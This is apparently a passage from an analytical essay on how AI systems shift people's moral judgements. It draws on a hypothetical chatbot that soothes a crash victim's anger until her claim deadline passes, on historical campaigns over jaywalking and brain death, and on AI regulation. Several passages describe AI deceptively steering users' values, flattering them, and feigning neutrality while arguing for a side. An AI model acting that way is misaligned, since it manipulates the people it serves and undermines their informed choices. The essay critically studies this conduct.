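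One of these is "reflective endorsement". At a chosen end date, the person looks back at what happened, and the AI fails if their dissatisfaction is above a set limit. Kanwal and Tran write this as *D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where *D* is the dissatisfaction, τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and ε is the limit. But the AI has helped to form θ_T, so the condition is circular again. If the chatbot soothes Rosa, she rates soothing 9 and has nothing to regret, and the same is true of regret if it leaves her alone. The condition therefore permits both, and the chatbot can't use it to choose between them.

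"Inner coherence" limits the conflict between a person's layers of preference. It doesn't protect Rosa, and may even count against her anger. She wants to sleep and she wants the company to answer for the crash, and the chatbot could end the conflict by removing the second wish.

The other three conditions do not rely on Rosa's later approval. "Bounded influence" compares how her preferences develop with the AI and how they would develop under some baseline, then limits the size and speed of the difference. This would block a sudden, complete change of heart. But somebody has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If Rosa's baseline were a kind friend who would also have calmed her down, the AI's soothing might meet the condition. The limit also slows Martin's loss of prejudice as much as Rosa's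 loss of a justified grievance. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that designers must then judge which changes are improvements.

"Epistemic integrity" means that an AI should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. The chatbot could not falsely tell Rosa that the company had tested its sensors. However, it could keep quiet about warnings the company had ignored, since this would leave her no more mistaken than before.

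Finally, "empowerment under uncertainty" means that the less sure an AI is about what someone wants, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future. Rosa's chatbot could comfort her while also helping her save evidence from the crash and reminding her of the deadline for a legal claim. She could then return to her complaint if she changed her mind.

Kanwal and Tran escape the circle only where they rely on something other than approval, such as evidence or a baseline. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that other attempts to correct people's preferences also need an outside standard. Economists may set aside choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but they cannot tell from preferences alone what counts as addiction or enough information. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent why people value things,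 so that the systems can tell a real change of mind from drift under pressure. Yet they describe a real change of mind as one that people would endorse on reflection. If people reflect after the AI has changed them, the justification is circular again.

### When the original values are the problem

Judging a change by a person's original values also assumes that nothing has already distorted those values. The philosopher Jon Elster challenged this assumption in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have without noticing why, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. Elster distinguishes this unnoticed change from deliberately training oneself to want less, which a person can do for good reasons.

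In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They felt no anger about their situation because they had never known anything else. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss it, they became much more discontented and began to demand better services from local officials. Someone who judged the programme by the women's earlier contentment might call it a failure. Nussbaum judges it by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as living in good health.

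The same could happen with technology. People who live beside a depot for delivery robots might have stopped complaining about collisions because nobody ever responded. A chatbot that avoided disturbing their calm would preserve the effect of years of neglect. But Nussbaum's approach must be used carefully, because anyone who wants to override other people's wishes can call them merely adaptive, as a company could with Rosa's anger.

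Some changes are so large that people can't judge them beforehand. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely treated farm animals. All your friends and relatives have become vampires, and they say it is wonderful. But they are judging as vampires, and you cannot know what it is like until you become one.

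The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes transformative experiences as those that teach a person what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and change their core preferences or goals. First love can do both. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman who cannot imagine motherhood can still decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about its value. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist.

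In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply the idea to law. One test of a policy is whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". They argue that this test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with either choice. They suggest that a measure of welfare might settle the matter, although it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared.

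Most changes in blame are much smaller than this. Rosa has been calm before and can roughly imagine being calm about the crash. But a mother deciding whether to forgive the company whose car killed her child may be unable to imagine what forgiveness would be like, or who she would be afterwards.

### Asking for consent first

Consent in advance avoids the circle, because the person who gives it has not yet changed. Rosa might have told her chatbot years ago to calm her down whenever she became too angry to sleep. Her consent would carry some weight, but she would have given it without knowing that a car would injure her or what the company would have done. It would also cover only the methods she had in mind, so if she expected breathing exercises, she did not agree to a careful selection of facts about road safety.

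People can also change their minds about what they agreed to. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Which request the assistant should follow may depend on whether Alice has reconsidered or is only hungry, and on whether the assistant has been soothing her worries about her health because this made her easier to satisfy.

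Consent works better when people agree to a process and leave the result open. Martin would never agree to lose his prejudice, because he does not think he has one. But he might agree to look at the evidence on who causes crashes and to hear the best arguments against his view. This would allow the welcome change that the veto blocked, and he could stop at any point, as Ammann's criterion of self-determination requires. Rosa could likewise agree to an honest discussion of her crash without knowing whether it would leave her calmer or angrier.

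### Being able to go back

An influence seems less worrying if its effects soon fade or the person can undo them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but the shift was strongest immediately afterwards and had receded by the next task. Teng and colleagues, by contrast, found that moral judgements were still changed after two weeks. A company that asks users whether a conversation helped as soon as it ends may therefore be asking when the chatbot's influence is greatest, and would learn more by asking again a month later.

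However, earlier judgements are not always better than later ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers how an AI should respond when people's moral preferences change over time. People may work out what they think as they answer questions, so their later answers can be better considered. The paper concludes that designers need to know why the answers changed before they decide which to follow.

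Being able to undo a change also helps only those who want to undo it. If the chatbot soothes Rosa, she will prefer to stay calm, and she may not think about her old anger again until the deadline for a claim has passed. As a safeguard, the chatbot could stop soothing her for a few weeks and then ask what she thinks. Elster noted that a preference which is only an adaptation to circumstances tends to disappear when the circumstances change, while one that comes from learning tends to last. If Rosa's anger returned as soon as the soothing stopped, she had probably never changed her mind about the company. If it did not return, she might have learned something, or the chatbot might have changed her permanently.

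### Approval that survives the truth

Telling people what an AI was trying to do could show researchers whether its reasons had persuaded them. It could also test Rosa's approval. She would learn how and why the chatbot had soothed her, and what investigators had found about the crash, and then say whether she still approved. If she did, her approval would count for more than approval that depended on her not knowing.

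Approval without this knowledge can be a very poor guide. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, about 50 users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs the AI had encouraged. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, but most kept these beliefs and expressed no regret. By contrast, the users who disowned messages the AI had drafted for them often felt regret as soon as they had sent them. They may have kept enough of their own standards to see that something was wrong.

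This suggests a way out of the circle in ordinary cases, because an influence seldom changes everything a person cares about. Rosa may have lost her anger but still believe that careless companies should be held responsible for the injuries they cause. If she learns that the company ignored warnings, she can use that belief to judge whether her calm is justified. Martin may always have believed that people should not be blamed for things they did not do. Once he knows who caused the crashes, he can use that belief to reject his old prejudice. Although Rosa and Martin had identical scores, the facts and the values each of them kept distinguish the two cases.

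The test can still fail when a change has affected nearly everything a person values. The old clown knew exactly how his father had made him walk comically and still approved, but after a lifetime in the circus he may have had few values left that would lead him to object. The test also cannot begin until somebody tells the person the truth, and a company that Rosa might sue has little reason to tell her before her deadline passes.

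## Who decides on the change and who gains from it

The company that Rosa might sue gains if her anger fades before the deadline, so it is badly placed to decide whether her anger should fade. The same problem arises when someone tries to change a whole society's moral responses. People who stand to gain from a change can still be right about it, and it may help everyone else too. But their interest gives others a reason to ask who chose the change, how they brought it about, who gained, who could object and whether anyone could undo it.

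In the 1920s, American motoring groups changed whom people blamed for deaths in the street. In 1968, a committee at Harvard proposed changing when doctors could declare a patient dead. Both changes largely succeeded, so we can see who gained from them. The questions of who decides and who gains also apply to a 2017 plan for winning public acceptance of self-driving cars, which are now on the road.

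### Who belonged in the street

In 1920 Bessie Buckley, a schoolteacher in Milwaukee, wrote to her newspaper to ask whether streets were for "commercial and pleasure traffic alone". *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) treats her letter as a sign that the question was still open. City people walked and let their children play in the streets, and crossed wherever they liked. Most of them thought that anyone who drove faster than a horse-drawn vehicle was solely to blame for any resulting harm, and many motorists agreed.

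Judges took much the same view. One ruled in 1913 that the streets of Chicago belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton quotes a New York judge who said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw. This tendency to blame drivers could be unfair. According to a safety expert of the time, the average juror made the car's owner pay no matter who had caused the accident.

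Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, at least three times as many as in the decade before. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Safety campaigns put up posters of mothers holding the limp bodies of their children, and parade floats showed cars as demons.

In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off its engine at 25 miles an hour. Local motoring businesses paid for a large campaign against it, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. Norton argues that carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs learned from the scare that they would have to fight for the car's place in the city. They needed people to see the street as a place for cars, where pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

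### Teaching people to laugh at pedestrians

Laws alone had not kept pedestrians out of the road. When Kansas City police tried to keep them out, some women hit the officers with parasols. Norton told the University of Virginia (2008) that people have to discredit a practice before police can crack down on it.

Motoring groups discredited people who crossed the road in the wrong place by calling them "jaywalkers", and safety campaigners used the word too. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. At first the word often meant a pedestrian who got in the way of other pedestrians. In 1915 the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name", but by 1924 it was in a standard American dictionary.

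Safety campaigns spread the word "jaywalker" through ridicule. In San Francisco, campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courts in front of laughing crowds. In New York, a clown played a jaywalker and let a slow-moving Model T hit him repeatedly. In Detroit, 1,300 schoolchildren watched a twelve-year-old stand trial for jaywalking, and a jury of pupils sentenced the child to wash blackboards for a week.

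The motoring groups also influenced how newspapers reported accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, gave newspapers forms for reporting accidents. It drew its own conclusions from the completed forms about who was at fault, and sent them back for the papers to print. George Graham, who ran the scheme, had announced before the first forms came in that pedestrians were to blame for most accidents. Within months Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected that this was a "smoke screen" for the motorists' own failings.

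Ridicule gives people no reason to think that pedestrians are at fault. The statistics offered a reason, but a party to the dispute had produced them. Some of the campaigning was more honest. Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards to explain that cutting corners had been acceptable with horse-drawn traffic but was now dangerous. The warning was true and may have saved lives. But cars had created the danger, and the warning rested on the assumption that pedestrians should be the ones to give way.

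Los Angeles became the model for other cities. Its council passed strict rules for pedestrians in 1924. A commission dominated by motoring groups had hired the researcher who drafted them. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it explained the rules on every radio station. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and amused crowds watched them return to the kerb. The club's representative told other cities that ridicule worked better than punishment. Ridicule also kept most cases away from judges, who might have found the new rules unlawful.

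Pedestrians did object. One Michigan couple collected about 15 warning cards by deliberately crossing in the wrong places. Others applied the insult to motorists, complaining of "jay drivers". The American Automobile Association offered a prize for a name for reckless motorists, but hardly anyone used the winner, "flivverboob". Norton thinks "jay driver" failed partly because it had no powerful backer, and partly because it was hard to picture the owner of a fast modern machine as a bumpkin.

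Norton denies that a democratic majority chose this change, but the evidence is mixed. Voters in Cincinnati sided with the motorists, though after a one-sided campaign, and they did not vote on whether pedestrians should take the blame for their own deaths. The club's representative in Los Angeles said that the rules were easy to sell to a "motor-minded" population, and another historian, Scott Bottles, argues that the public there decided in favour of cars.

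By 1930 most people agreed that a pedestrian who held up a car was a jaywalker. Over the next four decades engineers rebuilt cities for cars, so reversing the change would have meant rebuilding roads as well as changing opinions. California has partly reversed it. Since 2023, police there may stop people for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision.

### When a beating heart no longer meant life

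Before the mechanical ventilator, a patient whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then the heart stopped too. A ventilator could keep the heart beating, and American courts still counted such a patient as alive. In 1958 the Arkansas Supreme Court declared that a person who was breathing but unconscious "is not dead". Most people would have thought that a surgeon who took that person's heart for a transplant was killing them.

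Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) proposed that doctors should declare comatose patients dead if their brains had permanently stopped working. The patient had to be unresponsive even to intense pain, have no reflexes, and not try to breathe when doctors switched off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helped confirm the diagnosis. Doctors also had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

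The report gave two reasons for the change. Patients in this state placed a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and old criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs. Both are reasons for wanting to treat the patients as dead, but neither is evidence that they are. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog similarly separates the committee's confidence that a patient would never wake up from the less intuitive step of calling that patient dead.

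Historians and doctors still argue about how much the committee wanted organs. De Georgia (2014), in *History of brain death as death*, denies that transplantation was a main motive. Robert Schwab, a neurologist on the committee, had been working on the criteria since the 1950s. Its chairman, Henry Beecher, had asked for a meeting about "hopelessly unconscious" patients three months before the first human heart transplant. Rady and Verheijde (2012), in *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, use some of the same letters to argue the opposite. They quote Joseph Murray, the transplant surgeon on the committee, who asked whether society could do without organs "that are now being buried". They add that doctors needed a new definition of death to remove organs without committing homicide, but not to stop useless treatment.

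The point about stopping treatment is weaker for 1968 than for today. Clinton (2025) notes in *Defining Death Anew* that doctors then had no agreed way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator, and that the leading American court case on the subject came only in 1976. The committee could therefore have wanted the new definition for both purposes. It did at least state its interest in organs openly and advise that doctors involved in a transplant should not declare the donor dead.

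The Harvard committee claimed only medical authority, though its task was broader. Ten of its 13 members were physicians, and the others were a lawyer, a historian and a theologian. Its report acknowledged moral and religious issues, but called judging whether a patient met the criteria "solely a medical issue" and said that no new law should be necessary unless doctors disagreed. Schwab had thought that lawyers, medical examiners and the public would have to accept a new definition. By 1971 philosophers and theologians were attacking the committee, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous*.

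The people most affected by the change had the least say in it. In May 1968, before the report came out, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury, about 20 hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family had not consented and sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead.

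Elected legislatures eventually took up the question. Kansas passed the first law recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. A model law followed in 1980, and 37 states now use it. It counts a person as dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain have. Clinton argues that its drafters avoided saying how the two standards were related because they wanted everyone to accept the law. That won agreement but postponed the disagreement about what death is.

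The disagreement has returned, and a commission that began revising the model law in 2020 suspended the work in 2023. Doctors cannot reliably test for every function of the brain, and more families now challenge a diagnosis of brain death in court. Rady and Verheijde point out that an Islamic ruling of 1986 accepted brain death only if the brain had begun to disintegrate, which the usual tests do not establish. In November 2026, Stein reported in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* that bioethicists were questioning new guidelines for a procedure that keeps blood flowing through a donor's organs.

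New Jersey lets people refuse a diagnosis of brain death on religious grounds, which protects a minority without stopping others from donating. An article from Harvard (2016) describes a bolder alternative, favoured by Truog and a few other doctors. Lawmakers could have admitted that brain-dead patients were technically alive and let surgeons take organs from those who had consented. That would have changed a moral rule openly, instead of changing the meaning of a word so that the rule still seemed to hold. But the public would have been much harder to persuade, and people on waiting lists might have died in the meantime.

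### A plan to calm the public about self-driving cars

In September 2017, six months before the Herzberg crash, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argued in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* that the biggest obstacles to these cars might be psychological. They cited a survey in which 78 per cent of Americans said they were afraid to ride in one. They declared no competing interests, but the companies and politicians they were advising would have interests of their own.

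Much of the advice from Shariff and colleagues was about informing people. They said companies should warn people that crashes will happen, avoid promising perfection, and be open about software improvements. Politicians should explain the actual risks. Passengers and pedestrians should learn enough about how self-driving cars make decisions to predict what the cars will do. Shariff and colleagues also asked for clear rules about who is responsible for different kinds of accident.

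Even this advice involves choosing which facts to stress. The researchers expected people to fear a car that might sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians, so they suggested talking less about how a passenger's risk compares with other people's and more about how far total risk would fall. Both facts are relevant, and a company could honestly mention both. The comparison also raises a question of fairness, which a lower total risk does not answer.

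Another proposal was to appeal to people's self-image. The Toyota Prius, a hybrid car with a distinctive shape, let its owners show that they cared about the environment. A self-driving car could likewise let its owners present themselves as "safe, smart, and prosocial". Advertisers routinely make such appeals, and buyers usually know it. But the appeal would work just as well for a dangerous car. It also suits cars people own better than robotaxis they hail, and it offers nothing to pedestrians.

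Shariff and colleagues' most troubling suggestion was that regulators might use "fear placebos", Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser's term for cheap, highly visible gestures that ease public fear without reducing a technology's benefits. The suggestion was aimed at fears of very unlikely events, which could push politicians to impose stifling restrictions. Fear is unpleasant, so relieving it has some value in itself.

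A city might put uniformed inspectors beside robotaxi ranks, knowing that they will find nothing the company's own checks would miss. Few people would feel reassured if the city explained this. The measure therefore depends on people believing that it protects them, which makes it deceptive even if nobody lies. It would also calm people whose fear was justified. For example, such a placebo could have calmed people in Arizona about a test programme that investigators later faulted for poor safety.

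### Whether delay costs lives

Shariff and colleagues ended by arguing that self-driving cars are urgent, because human drivers kill people every day and each day of delay means more deaths that the cars would have prevented. This argument holds only if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars had done a tenth of that year's driving, about 2,000 fewer people would have died if the cars had half the risk of human drivers, and about 4,000 more if they had twice the risk. In 2017, nobody had the data to say which was closer to the truth.

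The evidence about Waymo is now much better. In 2025, its researchers published results for 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, the cars were in 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury. The company's later figures cover more than twice that distance and show similar reductions. Waymo stands to gain from these results, but it must report such crashes to the US federal safety regulator, so outsiders can check many of them.

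Deaths are harder to compare. Crashes kill roughly 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused less than one death over the distance in the 2025 study. The reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but it does not measure deaths. The results come from cities that Waymo chose and prepared for, and they do not apply to cars that other companies have built differently.

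For Waymo's cars, the case against delay has therefore become much stronger since 2017. Fear placebos have become harder to justify, because a company with good evidence can show it to people. In 2017, the case against delay would have applied equally to Uber's test cars, which had no such record.

Public trust in self-driving cars has not kept up with the evidence on their safety. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that 13 per cent of American drivers would trust a self-driving car, down from 19 per cent in early 2017, although the share who were afraid to ride in one also fell, from 78 to 61 per cent. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars that June. In October a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco, and a city politician called for local voters to have a say over driverless cars. In California, state agencies issue the permits,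 and cities have little power to refuse. The politician's complaint is about who has the authority to decide, so better safety figures do not resolve it.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal regulator opened an investigation into whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time. Both the comparison with a human driver and the car's caution beforehand matter for blame, but Waymo's comparison takes the car's original speed as given, much as the Boy Scouts' cards took the presence of cars as given. In the 1920s the carmakers' trade group answered such questions for the newspapers, whereas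 here an independent regulator could ask its own.

### Interest and control of the facts

| | Jaywalking | Brain death | 2017 plan for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the change | Motoring groups, then city councils | A mostly medical committee, then courts and legislatures | Researchers proposed it to companies and politicians |
| By what means | Ridicule, slanted statistics, lessons in school and law | Published criteria, then law | Information, appeals to self-image and fear placebos |
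| Who gained | Motorists and carmakers | Transplant patients, hospitals, doctors and some families | Carmakers, and people whom safer cars would spare |
| Who could object | Pedestrians, with little money behind them | Critics and families, but not the patients | The public, if it could recognise a placebo |
| Could anyone undo it | Partly, at great cost | The law, but not the removal of an organ | Policies and opinions, but not deaths from crashes or delay |

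Someone gained in every case, so gain alone cannot make a change illegitimate. Transplant surgeons and the patients whose lives they saved both gained from the new definition of death. It matters more whether those who gain also control the facts others would need to object. The Harvard committee published its criteria and reasons, and critics have used them against it ever since. By contrast, the carmakers' trade group collected the accident reports and decided what to conclude from them. A fear placebo gives the public a false impression of which measures protect it.

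The jaywalking campaign also discouraged objections by using clowns to ridicule pedestrians. A pedestrian could dispute an argument about safety, but responding to a clown would only make them look more foolish. The adoption of brain death has a different weakness, because an open process does little for an unconscious patient whose family nobody consults.

### What the rules forbid

Laws and company policies now limit how AI systems may influence people. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques when these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether or not the developer intended these effects. A separate clause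 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

Rosa might have a case under this law if a chatbot deceptively soothed her until the deadline for her claim had passed, because she could point to a decision and a financial loss. Ana, who dropped her campaign after a chatbot calmed her down, would find it harder to show significant harm. The ban applies only to AI systems, so it would not have stopped the jaywalking campaign and would not stop a minister from using a fear placebo.

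The ban is poorly suited to slow changes in values. Suppose that over two years an assistant makes its users slightly more likely to blame a backup driver and slightly less likely to blame a company. There may be no single decision that stands out and no loss to any user that a court could measure. The Act's preamble mentions harm that builds up over time, so a case isn't outside the law just because the change is slow. But the Act regulates distorted decisions that cause harm, and people's moral judgments can change without their making any such decision.

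Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion. Claude should treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if it would not be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document, forbids the company's models to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, including by concealing facts or choosing which views to emphasise. Teng's chatbot, which claimed to be neutral while arguing for a side, would have broken both sets of rules.

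The constitution comes closer than the AI Act to covering slow change. It warns that a model that talks to many people could have an outsized effect on what society thinks, and that users could come to depend on it in ways they would not endorse on reflection. But asking what users would endorse is circular if the model has already changed their values. The Model Spec covers gradual steering by a model with an agenda, but a model might shift its users' values without one, as a by-product of answering them pleasantly.

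Each document guides how a company trains its models, and that company can rewrite it. The documents give users no vote on changes and provide no independent judge of whether a model has broken the rules. Neither the AI Act nor the two company documents require anyone to measure how people's values change over months of use. Without such measurements, developers, users and regulators could all miss a slow change, and nobody would have decided on it.

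### Whether people want AI to influence them

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in response to a survey question about how an AI should behave. The question did not mention influence, but 265 people, or 18 per cent, rejected an AI that was biased or tried to influence its users, which made this the most commonly rejected trait. Only 12 wanted such an AI.

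The other 82 per cent would not necessarily accept being influenced. Most of them did not mention the subject, and they might have objected if asked. The 18 per cent also combines people who dislike bias with people who dislike persuasion. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and two researchers who independently sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

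People's reasons were partly about authority. Some wanted the AI to leave decisions to them. Others suspected that its designers, or companies, governments and religious bodies, had built in their own views. One person objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another to a "woke/liberal" one. A developer that tried to remove all influence would have trouble satisfying both people.

Many people also asked for things that could change them. Nearly a quarter wanted an AI that was helpful, kind or supportive, and some wanted emotional support. One person thought it should encourage people to care about others and all living things. Another wanted answers that matched their own religious views, which might keep them from ever reconsidering them. People often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. By that standard, an assistant could comfort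 Rosa when she asked, but should not decide for itself that she would be better off without her anger.

People's survey answers can differ from the choices they make when using a product. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering chatbot, even though it left them less willing to make amends, so a company could cite its users' ratings as evidence that they welcomed its influence. A survey about authority would have to be more specific. It could describe a particular change, such as blaming backup drivers less, and ask whether a carmaker, a government or an AI developer may try to cause it, and how.
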